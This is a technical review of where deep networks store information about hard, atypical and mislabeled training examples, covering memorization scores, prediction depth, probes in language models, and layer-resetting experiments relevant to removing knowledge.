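# Where deep networks store information about hard examples, and how chosen knowledge is removed from them

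## What hard examples are and what removing knowledge means

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "horse", through a long calculation learned from examples. A trained network gets most examples right by applying general rules that also work on new inputs, but it gets some right only because they were in its training data. Researchers who study memorization try to find out which examples these are, where the network stores information about them, and whether that information can be removed without damaging the rest of the network. Removal can also target whole subjects or skills. It may be needed because a person withdraws consent to the use of their data, or because a developer wants a model to lose a dangerous ability.

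A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. The units are single neurons in a fully connected layer and channels in a convolutional layer, which scans an image with small filters. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs, which depend on the input. The weights are the adjustable numbers that connect one layer to the next. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the given labels. The weights stay fixed once training ends. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

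Deep networks have ample capacity to memorize. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that standard methods reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, even when every label is random.

### Measuring difficulty

A hard example is one that models trained without it usually get wrong, or one that a network learns late. Feldman's memorization score makes the first half of this precise:

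$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big)-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

Here S is the training set, x_i is an example in it, y_i is its label, A is the training procedure and h is the trained network. The probabilities are over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose that 98 of 100 networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, and 12 of 100 trained without it do. The score is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86, with a standard error of about 0.035 because the number of networks is small. The score is close to zero for an ordinary photograph that nearly every network labels correctly without training on it, and also for an example that the network never fits.

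Leaving out each of 50,000 images in turn would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. In a batch of 4,000 networks, each image was therefore present for roughly 2,800 and absent for 1,200. They used ResNet-50, a common convolutional design. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, 18,099 images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored 0.3 or more. These figures are probably somewhat high for networks trained on all the data, since smaller training sets tend to increase memorization, but hard examples are clearly a substantial share of the data. For language models, which have no single label to get right, the survey *Memorization in deep learning* by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describes a version that keeps the subtraction but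 replaces "correct label" with another measure of performance, such as the share of words predicted correctly.

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines an example's consistency score as the chance that a network that did not train on the example gets it right, averaged over training sets that contain from 10% to 90% of the available data. At a single size, this is the second term of the memorization score (0.12 in the case above), and because networks fit nearly all their training data, one score is roughly one minus the other. Averaging over sizes also captures how much data an example needs. Networks classify a plain photograph of a chair correctly after training on little data, but may still misclassify a throne made of swords after training on a lot. They do worse than chance on some ambiguous images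 because the general pattern leads them to the wrong class.

Both scores require training thousands of networks, but learning time requires only one. It is the earliest epoch after which the network always classifies the example correctly. The idea goes back to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, in which Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for a single epoch from each of 100 different starting points. With real images, the network classified many examples correctly in almost every run or incorrectly in almost every run. When random noise replaced the images, the examples differed no more than they would by chance.

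*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) explains why networks learn exceptions late in terms of the gradient, the direction of weight change that lowers the loss fastest. Each training step follows the average of the gradients of many examples, so changes that help many examples add up and changes that help only one get diluted. In the paper's toy case, each of four training examples has one feature of its own and one feature common to all. The average gradient is four times as strong on the common feature, so training ends with a weight of 0.8 on that feature and 0.2 on each private one. On a fifth, unseen example, the model's output reaches 80% of the correct value. Without the common feature, the model fits each of the four examples through its private feature and outputs zero on the fifth.

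Learning time takes little compute to measure, but it is noisy. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class sibling of CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between their score and a smoother relative of learning time, the network's confidence in the right label averaged over training so far. Results for learning time itself are weaker. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, report only a moderate correlation between learning time and the memorization score. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measured a correlation of 0.52 between learning times from two runs that differed only in their random seed. Learning time is therefore reliable enough to sort a dataset into broad groups, but not to judge a single image.

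### Atypical and mislabeled examples

Examples with high memorization scores are either atypical or mislabeled. Atypical examples have correct labels but resemble few others in the training set. In experiments, researchers have usually assigned the wrong labels on purpose.

Feldman uses a long-tail argument to explain why fitting atypical examples can raise accuracy on new data. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations (birds in foliage, birds against the sky, birds close up), of which a few are common and very many are rare. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, another member will probably appear in a test set of similar size, so memorizing the single example helps. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing its example gains almost nothing. A learner cannot tell these cases apart from one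 example, so it has to fit the useless examples to benefit from the useful ones.

In Feldman's model, each example that appears only once in the training data adds a fixed expected amount to the error on new data if the learner fails to fit it. With 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and n = 50,000 training examples, that amount is about 0.47/n. Around 17% of the examples appear once, and not fitting them adds about 7 percentage points to the error, when the best possible error is about 15%. The argument also covers some wrongly labeled examples, because the given label is still the best guess available in a sparse region. It doesn't extend to dense regions, where the right label can be inferred from neighboring examples and fitting the wrong one can only do harm.

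Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in real data. Removing the roughly 32% of ImageNet examples with high scores lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. This is weak support, because removing any image also removes some of the data on common patterns. Their better evidence comes from 1,015 pairs of images in CIFAR-100. Each pair links a memorized training image to a test image of the same class whose accuracy depends on it. Removing the training images in those pairs lowered accuracy on the linked test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The most strongly linked pairs were mostly near-duplicate photographs, an unintended result of how the dataset was made. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those were similar images that didn't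 come from the same set of photographs.

Whether memorizing helps depends on the data. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an extra random label, trained a small add-on classifier to predict it from the network's activations, and penalized the network whenever the classifier succeeded. On ImageNet, this penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy, and on a version of ImageNet with many classes that have few examples, the network could no longer predict the rare classes correctly. These results fit the long-tail argument that memorizing helps where there are few examples to learn from. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features also helps with new combinations of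 them.

Most experiments on location nevertheless use mislabeled examples. Scoring a dataset requires training thousands of networks, whereas randomly changing a tenth of the labels takes seconds and produces examples that a network can mostly fit only by memorizing. However, mislabeled examples behave differently from atypical ones. Maini, Garg and colleagues trained networks on one half of a dataset, continued training on the other half, and recorded when the networks permanently stopped predicting the label they had been trained on for each example from the first half. They forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. The likely reason is that the second half contains many ordinary images that resemble the mislabeled one, which move the network's prediction back toward the true class, but almost none that resemble the rare one. Learning time separates the two kinds of example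 poorly. As a detector of wrong labels on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while forgetting time scored 0.94.

The difference between mislabeled and atypical examples also matters when cleaning a dataset. Jiang and colleagues removed the examples with the lowest consistency scores from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy rose at first as they removed mislabeled examples, but began to fall after about 10,000 removals, when they were also removing rare examples with correct labels. A network may therefore store atypical examples in a different place from the one found using mislabeled examples.

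### What "where" can mean

Kozal and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which parts of a network memorize. Some evidence points to the last layers, and some to neurons scattered throughout the network. Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions.

In one sense, a layer stores information if an observer can read it from the layer's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier fitted to those activations. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) uses probes to define prediction depth, the earliest layer from which all later probes agree with the network's final answer. Becker and colleagues' add-on classifiers are also probes. In a vision transformer (an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) trained on ImageNet, they recovered almost none of the random labels after the first of 12 layers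 and a large share in the later ones. The first layer's activations still contain plenty of detail about each image, but a simple classifier can rarely use it to recover the label until later layers. When the researchers penalized memorization at the last layer only, the readable information fell there and rose in layers 2 to 6.

A different question is what the prediction depends on. To test this, the experimenter interferes with the network and checks whether the prediction gets worse. Two methods are ablation (switching off a part, usually by setting it to zero) and rewinding (resetting one layer's weights to their values at an earlier point in training). Different kinds of interference can give different results. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, split the images of one CIFAR-10 class at random between two labels and then added noise to the trained network. Noise in the activations steadily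 moved predictions from one of these labels to the other, but noise in the inputs or the weights did not. Dependence also doesn't reliably show where information is stored. Switching off the first layer ruins every prediction, although that layer may hold nothing specific to the example, and if two parts hold the same information, switching off only one of them may change nothing.

Removal depends most on which weights hold the information, meaning the weights that training changed to fit the example. Feldman and Zhang tested the last layer by training a ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything below that layer, and retraining only the last layer on thousands of random subsets. Just 38 examples then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The last layer classified the hard examples correctly without training on them because the frozen layers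 already placed them next to others of their class. So in this network, most of the memorization was in the weights below the last layer, even though the label is easiest to read at the end.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly mislabeled examples push on each layer's weights during training. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, mislabeled examples did not push on any layer markedly harder than correctly labeled ones did. This evidence is still indirect, since a large push early in training can cancel out later.

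Information about hard examples may have no single location. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels. All of them fitted the training images almost perfectly, but they disagreed on new images with growing confidence. Networks that store the same labels can thus be quite different functions, and a location found in one training run needs checking in others. In larger training sets, each example needed fewer repetitions even though the labels had nothing in common, so the networks did not learn each label separately. Arpit and colleagues had earlier found that more data slowed memorization in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, so the benefit of larger training sets may depend on the setup.

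### What counts as removal

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove a skill, knowledge of a subject, or the influence of chosen training examples. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should still perform well.

The standard for removing training examples is a retrained reference model, trained from scratch without the forget set. The unlearned model should match its accuracy on the forgotten examples. In the worked case above, networks that never trained on the photograph still label it correctly 12 times in 100, so a successful removal should leave about that rate. A rate of zero would be a sign that the network had trained on the photograph. If the photograph were an ordinary one with a memorization score near zero, the unlearned model should still label it correctly. Removal should change the model's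 predictions on hard examples. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses memorization scores to build forget sets of graded difficulty, on the reasoning that examples learned late take more steps to unlearn and put performance on the remaining data at greater risk.

Removing a subject or a skill has a different standard, which is that the model should no longer be able to answer questions about the subject or do the task. Leaving a list of documents out of training may not achieve this, because a model can learn the same knowledge from other texts or infer it from general rules. Removal has also failed if the model no longer gives an answer but could still produce it. One way to detect this is a relearning test, which trains the model a little further and measures how fast the knowledge returns.

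De-memorization weakens memorized content as a whole, without targeting chosen examples. Maini, Mozer and colleagues did this by reserving some units for individual examples during training and switching those units off afterwards. The network then forgot most of the wrong labels it had fitted. It also forgot some correctly labeled examples, mostly atypical or ambiguous ones, which Feldman argues can be worth memorizing.

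## The depth at which a network settles on an answer

A network gives its answer at the last layer, but a probe can often read the same answer from an earlier layer, and how much earlier depends on the example. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur use this depth, which they call prediction depth, to measure an example's difficulty. Unlike learning time, prediction depth describes how the trained network processes an example.

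### Measuring prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues ran every training image through the trained network and recorded the activations after each layer. To probe a layer for a given image, they found the 30 training images with the closest activations at that layer and took the most common label among them as the probe's prediction. They placed these probes on the raw pixels, after each main layer or block of layers, and on the final output. Using 3 or 10 neighbors instead of 30 changed the probes' accuracy very little.

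The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all these probes agree with the network's final answer, or 0 if they agree from the raw pixels onward. The table gives invented probe predictions for three images in a five-layer network.

| Image | Pixels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 (output) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph of a horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | 0 |
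| Horse half hidden by a fence | deer | horse | dog | horse | horse | horse | 3 |
| Horse with the training label "truck" | horse | horse | horse | horse | truck | truck | 4 |

For the second image, the probe after layer 1 gives the final answer, but the next probe gives a different one, so the depth is 3. The third image is a horse mislabeled as a truck, and the network has memorized that label. Its neighbors are mostly other horses until layer 4, where its activations lie among those of the trucks. The probes are compared with the network's own answer, which may be wrong, so wrong predictions also have a depth, as do predictions for images the network never trained on.

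The result depends heavily on the type of probe. A nearest-neighbor probe has no weights to fit, so it succeeds only once the network has brought images of the same class close together. Baldock and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which fits straight boundaries between the classes. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, this probe separated the entire CIFAR-10 training set after the first convolution, so by that standard almost every training image would have settled there. Prediction depth measures the layer at which images cluster by class, which can be well after the layer where a more flexible probe could tell the classes apart.

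Comparing each image with the whole training set at every layer is slow. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which presents a visual tool for inspecting classifiers, speeds this up by compressing the activations and using approximate nearest-neighbor search.

### What late-settling predictions have in common

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each with a different random tenth of the images held out, and another 25 on the full training set. The networks' accuracy was modest by the standards of the field, with ResNet18 reaching 83% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100.

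An image's depth was similar in networks that started from different random weights. It also carried over between designs, more strongly between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected one. Depth is therefore partly a property of the image.

Networks agreed less on images whose predictions settled late. Each image was missing from the training data of about 25 of the 250 networks, and the researchers measured how many of these agreed on its class. When predictions for an image settled early, nearly all of them agreed. The minimum agreement fell in a straight line as the average depth rose. Early-settling predictions were also more often correct, although on some images almost every network settled early on the same wrong class. On test images, the depth in one network predicted how well 24 others agreed, so a single network is enough to use this relationship.

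Images that settled in later layers also tended to be learned later in training. The clearest example is VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomized. Early in training, the networks classified many mislabeled images by their true class, and they switched to the given labels only later. Probes on the trained networks showed the same order across layers. Mislabeled images lay near others of their true class in the early layers and joined the class of their wrong label only in the late layers.

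Images on which the network settles late tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, where its answer changes. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, Baldock and colleagues found that the depth at which the network settled had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two highest output scores. Its correlation with the estimated size of the smallest change to the image that would alter the answer was −0.69. Both the gap and the size of the change were measured on a logarithmic scale.

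The training method also affects the depth at which a network settles on an answer. In a smaller experiment on telling horses from deer, researchers used a loss that gives no further training signal once an answer is correct, and took very small steps, each computed from all the images. The average gap between the output scores shrank from 16 to 0.0002, and the images clustered by class only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell from about 88% to 70%, so the small gap may not have caused the late clustering. The experiment does show that the same images can settle early in one network and late in another.

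### Four kinds of example

Each image has two average depths, one from networks trained on it and one from networks that were not. Comparing the two gives four extreme kinds of example, which Baldock and colleagues illustrate with the CIFAR-10 class "bird".

Small garden birds are easy examples, and the network settles on an answer for them early whether they are held out or in the training set. It also settles early on birds in flight against a blue sky when they are held out, but usually on "airplane". When they are in the training set, it settles late, because it has to arrive at "bird" although its early layers place them among the airplanes. These images look like a different class, and mislabeled examples behave the same way.

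Ostriches show the opposite pattern. The network settles early on "bird" for ostrich images it was trained on, but for held-out ones it settles late and often on a wrong class. Baldock and colleagues call such images ambiguous unless the label is given. The remaining kind, which includes unclear photographs and rare types of bird, is ambiguous with or without the label, and the network settles late in both cases.

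This comparison helps separate mislabeled images from atypical ones, which learning time tends to mix up. When held out, mislabeled images settle early and many atypical ones settle late. But it cannot distinguish a correctly labeled bird that resembles an airplane from a mislabeled airplane, or a rare type of bird from a bad photograph. Someone who used the two depths to clean a dataset could still discard useful rare examples. The comparison also requires many training runs, whereas a single depth requires only one.

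For images that are ambiguous unless the label is given, an early layer can be more accurate than the full network. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fit this description and classified them with the probe at layer 4 of ResNet18. The probe classified 98% of them correctly, compared with 25% for the full network. However, much of this difference comes from how they chose the images. An image that settles at an early layer when it is in the training set has neighbors of the correct class in the early layers. If it settles at a late layer when held out, the network's final answer differs from the predictions of at least some earlier probes. Selecting for both mostly picks out images that the early layers get right and the output gets wrong. Finding these images also requires their labels, so the result can't be used directly to improve a classifier.

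A milder version of the effect appears without this selection. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) divided a VGG-19 network and a vision transformer into five stages each and fitted probes at several depths. On the CIFAR-10 test set, probe accuracy usually peaked one or two stages before the end.

### True classes in networks trained on wrong labels

If mislabeled images stay near their true class in the early layers, a network that has memorized wrong labels should still contain information about the right ones. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of this information a probe can recover. They replaced training labels at random with a set probability and trained each network until it fitted nearly all the labels or reached 500 epochs. At each layer, their probe groups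 the training images by the same corrupted labels the network was trained on and finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each group's activations. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions form the smallest angle with the image's activations.

When each label in a ten-class dataset has an 80% chance of being replaced with a random one, about 72% of the labels end up wrong, because some random labels happen to be correct. A fully connected network trained with such labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, classified 34% of test images correctly, while probes on its later layers scored over 80%. A convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST scored 25%, while probing it gave about 75%. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested eight pairings of network and dataset at four noise levels between 20% and 80%. The probe on the best layer beat the network in 31 of the 32 cases. The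 exception was ResNet-18 at the lowest noise level. Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy favors the probe a little, but not enough to explain gaps of 46 or 50 points.

This probably works because the true class is still the largest group under each label. At the 80% level, about 28% of the images labeled "7" are real sevens, and each other digit makes up only 8%. A probe that summarizes all the images with that label can therefore pick up the true class, whereas training pushed the network to fit every image separately.

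Some of the recovered information may not come from training. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) found that probes score well above chance even on untrained networks with random weights. In ResNet-18 with heavy label noise, probes on some early layers of the untrained network were more accurate than the network itself ever was during training. An early layer can therefore get a high probe score just by preserving the content of the image.

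The follow-up also tracked the probes during training and found that, in most networks, their accuracy and the network's rose together to an early peak. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as it memorized the wrong labels, while the best probes' accuracy fell less and leveled off. Memorization seems to have hidden much of what the network had learned earlier without erasing it.

To test whether the network could use this information, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a simpler probe with one direction per class. They then replaced the weights of the network's output layer with these directions. In most cases, accuracy on new images rose without further training. ResNet-18 was again the main exception, and the edit lowered its accuracy at low noise levels. When they made the edit partway through training and then continued training on the wrong labels, accuracy often fell again, though usually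 not as far as without the edit.

In the networks that improved, the layer before the output contained usable information about the true classes that the original output weights did not use. In many of the networks, probes on the later hidden layers could also recover nearly all the memorized labels of the training images, so the wrong labels were not stored only in the output weights. The same activations can therefore be used to predict the true class for new images and the wrong label for memorized ones. Neither study included transformers.

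### Depth in language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it settles on each token at its own depth. The usual probe is a tuned lens, which converts a layer's activations into the form that the model's output step takes as input, then applies that step to rank the possible next tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied a tuned lens to four open models released between 2019 and 2024.

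The early layers mostly favored common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases after the first layer, but in only about a third of cases at the end. Around 80% of these early predictions changed before the output. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The layer at which a token reached the top rank also depended on the preceding tokens. When Pythia correctly produced a three-token fact, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

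These layers are where a token first becomes the top prediction, whereas prediction depth requires it to remain the top prediction in all later layers. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stricter measure. But they sorted tokens by type and frequency, not by whether the model had memorized them, so the results don't show that the model settles late on memorized text.

Another test, on multiple-choice questions, did not rely on the lens. It copied activations from a run in which the model judged whether a text was positive or negative into a run in which the model had to answer A, B, C or D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the activations were copied into an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied into a late one. The switch came at about the depth where the lens had shown the valid options reaching the top ranks,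 which is good evidence that the lens tracks something the model uses.

Harder problems do not necessarily use more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on the rest of the computation. The layers that mattered for later tokens were no deeper when mathematics problems were harder or when questions required more reasoning steps. They tested only 20 examples per difficulty level, so they could have missed a small shift. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect on later tokens, but it affected the token being predicted as much as skipping earlier layers did. The two studies are compatible, because a token can become readable late even if the model uses the same layers for every problem.

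Early exit applies the idea of settling by stopping the computation at an intermediate layer when the next token seems certain. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) tested it on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a trained converter, similar to the tuned lens, at half depth. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable choices. When 90% of early tokens had to be acceptable, the smallest model could exit early for 96% of its tokens on arithmetic word problems, but only 8% when explaining everyday topics in Chinese.

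Yet early exit produced many wrong arithmetic answers. Each of the three models solved all 60 test problems when run in full, but they solved only 10, 12 and 28 with early exit at a moderate confidence threshold. The model that solved 12 had an acceptance rate of 87% on this material. A typical response contained about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five carried the answer, so errors on those five barely changed the average. An average depth over many tokens can likewise hide late settling in the few that matter most. Digits that settle late do not explain every failure, though, because the model also predicts later tokens from text that contains its earlier mistakes.

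Newer models appear to leave less room for early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models stop as soon as their intermediate output closely matched their final output, which a real system could not know in advance. On a multiple-choice test, with accuracy loss kept within about 5%, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers and Llama3-8B only 0.2%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did not fit the trend, as it could skip 7.3%.

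The choice of probe probably explains part of the difference from Kaplan's figures. Wei, Du and colleagues applied each model's output step directly to the intermediate activations. When Kaplan did this at the middle layer of a small Qwen model, at most 1.4% of the resulting tokens were acceptable. With a trained converter, 61% to 78% were acceptable, so the activations contained information that the model's own output step could not decode.

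### What a probe cannot show

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but the network may not use it there. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's edited networks, the true classes were readable just before the output, but the original output weights gave wrong answers. Similarly, if an image has depth 0, a probe can read its class from the pixels, before any of the network's weights have acted on them.

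Late settling also does not prove that the late weights store the example, because the activations at any layer depend on the weights in all earlier layers. Suppose training changes the first layer so that a horse image mislabeled as a truck moves 5% of the way toward the trucks, and each later layer doubles the shift by a rule that applies to every image. The horse is then 10% of the way after layer 2, 20% after layer 3, 40% after layer 4 and 80% after layer 5. Its nearest neighbors become trucks only at layer 5, but the weights that changed to fit this image are all in layer 1.

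Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that memorization occurs mainly in the deeper layers. The same caution applies insofar as they infer this from the shape of the activations, because finding out which weights hold a memorized example requires changing the weights.

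## Resetting, retraining and replacing whole layers

Researchers test whether a layer's weights hold memorized information by changing those weights and checking which predictions stay the same. They have reset a layer to its values from earlier in training, retrained it on correctly labeled examples only, and replaced it with the same layer from another network. In image classifiers, these experiments have produced apparently opposite results on whether memorization happens in the late layers.

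### Resetting a layer to its starting weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, developed the basic method. They saved a network's weights before training and after every epoch. Once training was over, they put one layer's starting weights back, left all the other layers alone, and measured accuracy on test images without any further training. If w_k(t) stands for the weights of layer k after t epochs and training lasts T epochs, resetting layer d leaves each layer k with the weights

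$$w_k^{\text{reset}}=\begin{cases} w_k(0) & \text{if } k=d\\ w_k(T) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The starting weights are random, so resetting a layer to them erases what it learned from the training data. If accuracy holds up, the network can do without what that layer learned, as long as the other layers stay unchanged. In a harsher version of the test, the researchers gave the layer new random weights instead of its starting weights. In the 2022 journal version, they call a layer robust if resetting it does little harm and critical if accuracy collapses. They set no fixed threshold because most layers were clearly one or the other.

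In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. Resetting any later layer to its starting weights had little effect, but replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. The later layers therefore needed their particular starting weights, probably because the rest of the network had adapted to them. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether the layer was critical.

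Which layers were critical also depended on the architecture. They were the early layers in VGG networks, but in ResNets they were spread across the network, mostly at the start of each stage, where the size of the image representation changes. The other blocks of a ResNet add a correction to an unchanged copy of their input, so most of the information gets through even if the correction is random. Resetting one of these blocks in a ResNet-50 raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 9.8% on average, and on ImageNet, a harder task, from 34.7% to 38.5%.

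Layers that could each be reset alone with little harm usually could not all be reset together. Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet-152 performed poorly when they reset all its individually robust blocks at once, but that they could reset about half if they chose the blocks more carefully, for instance by taking every other one. Testing one layer at a time can therefore miss information that several layers store jointly or in duplicate.

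A reset also creates a combination of weights that never existed during training, so accuracy may fall because the layers no longer work together. In some networks trained with batch normalization, a step that rescales the activations, returning a layer to its weights after one epoch lowered accuracy more than returning it to its random initial weights. The drop in accuracy after a reset therefore does not simply measure how much learning the reset undid.

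These experiments measured accuracy on new images, not on memorized ones. To study memorization, later researchers mislabeled some of the training images and rewound layers to different points in training.

### The case for the late layers

Stephenson and colleagues assigned random labels to half of the CIFAR-100 training images and trained networks for up to 1,000 epochs, until the networks had memorized nearly all of those images. They then looked at how the images of each class were arranged at each layer.

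The activations of all the images in a class form a cloud of points. To measure how well a layer separates the classes, the researchers imagined placing each cloud at random on one of two sides and asked whether a flat boundary could divide the two sides. The more dimensions the activations have, the more often this is possible. The layer's capacity is

$$\alpha = P/N$$

where P is the number of classes and N is the number of dimensions at which about half of the random assignments can be separated. Small, compact clouds give a high capacity. A flat boundary in N dimensions can separate about 2N unrelated points, so with 50 images per class and no structure at all, the capacity is 2/50, or 0.04.

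The researchers measured capacity for the randomly labeled images twice, once with the images grouped by true class and once by the random label used in training. At the epoch with the highest test accuracy, the capacity for the true classes rose with depth, even though the network was being trained on other labels for these images. The capacity for the random labels stayed near 0.04 at every layer.

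By the end of training, the early layers of VGG-16 had barely changed by this measure. But from the second-to-last convolutional layer onward, the capacity for the random labels rose sharply, and the capacity for the true classes fell below its earlier value. ResNet-18 showed the same change in its last two layers. AlexNet, an older and smaller convolutional network, showed a weaker change in its last three layers.

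Rewinding provides stronger evidence than this measure, which, like a probe, describes what the activations contain. Stephenson and colleagues took the VGG-16 network after 1,000 epochs and rewound one layer at a time to various earlier epochs. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer gave more than 90% of the test accuracy of the best early-stopped model, which is the same network saved at its most accurate epoch.

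The three fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer kept their final weights during the rewinding and still worked with the rewound layer. Evidently they could not preserve the damage from memorization on their own. The effect also appeared in the other networks. Rewinding AlexNet's last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy, and in ResNet-18 the last two layers had an effect. For the final layer of ResNet-18, the best epoch to return to was the random start, so the gain there came from discarding what the layer had learned rather than from restoring an earlier, better version.

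Rewinding can help because networks learn little from random labels at first. Stephenson and colleagues explain this by splitting the gradient of the loss into two parts:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\Big\langle \sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\nabla N_c(x)\Big\rangle + \big\langle \nabla \log Z(x)\big\rangle$$

Here the angle brackets are averages over the training images, N_c(x) is the network's raw score for class c, p(c|x) is 1 for the label used in training and 0 for the others, and Z(x) is the sum of e^{N_c(x)} over all classes. Only the first part depends on the labels. As in Chatterjee and Zielinski's account, the contributions of images that really belong to one class add up, while those of images given the same random label cancel, except for a chance remainder that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of images. Near the start of training, the part that does not depend on the labels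 is also small when both parts are measured relative to the average gradient.

This derivation applies to every layer, so it explains when memorization happens but not where. The early layers also kept learning. Their gradients did not vanish, and their weights took longer to settle than those of the late layers, although their activations settled sooner. Some of the changes to the early layers' weights late in training could therefore have helped the network fit the random labels without visibly altering the class clouds.

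### Retraining a layer on clean examples only

Maini, Mozer and colleagues ran three experiments on ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, and reached a different conclusion. They trained these networks for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, usually with 10% of the labels wrong. In the two larger networks, they treated groups of layers as single layers.

In the first experiment, the gradient comparison already mentioned, no layer stood out. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the mislabeled 10% of images produced a total gradient about as large as that of the other 90%, or roughly nine times as large per image. The two groups' gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions, was below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

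Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Training drives the total gradient toward zero, and in any layer, two parts that nearly cancel must be about equal in size and opposite in direction. The total was much smaller than either part, so the gradients could look much the same in every layer even if the network stored the wrong labels in only a few.

Maini and colleagues counted how many mislabeled training images still received their wrong labels after rewinding. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on this number. The whole network gave fewer than 20% of these images their wrong labels until about epoch 30. Yet rewinding a single layer to an earlier epoch often left the memorized labels intact. The layers that mattered differed between networks and datasets. In ResNet-50, the third group of layers was the most important on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. But rewinding these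 layers also tended to damage predictions for correctly labeled images, so they may simply carry information used in every prediction.

The researchers designed the retraining experiment to avoid this problem. They reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labeled images only. They then tested the network on the mislabeled images. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all of these images the wrong labels from its original training.

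Suppose the network has memorized a horse as a truck, and the earlier layers already place this horse among the trucks. If those layers are frozen and a later layer is retrained only on real trucks, it will learn to classify everything in that region as a truck, including the horse. The information needed for the wrong label must then be in the frozen layers, because the retraining data contains nothing about which horses were labeled as trucks.

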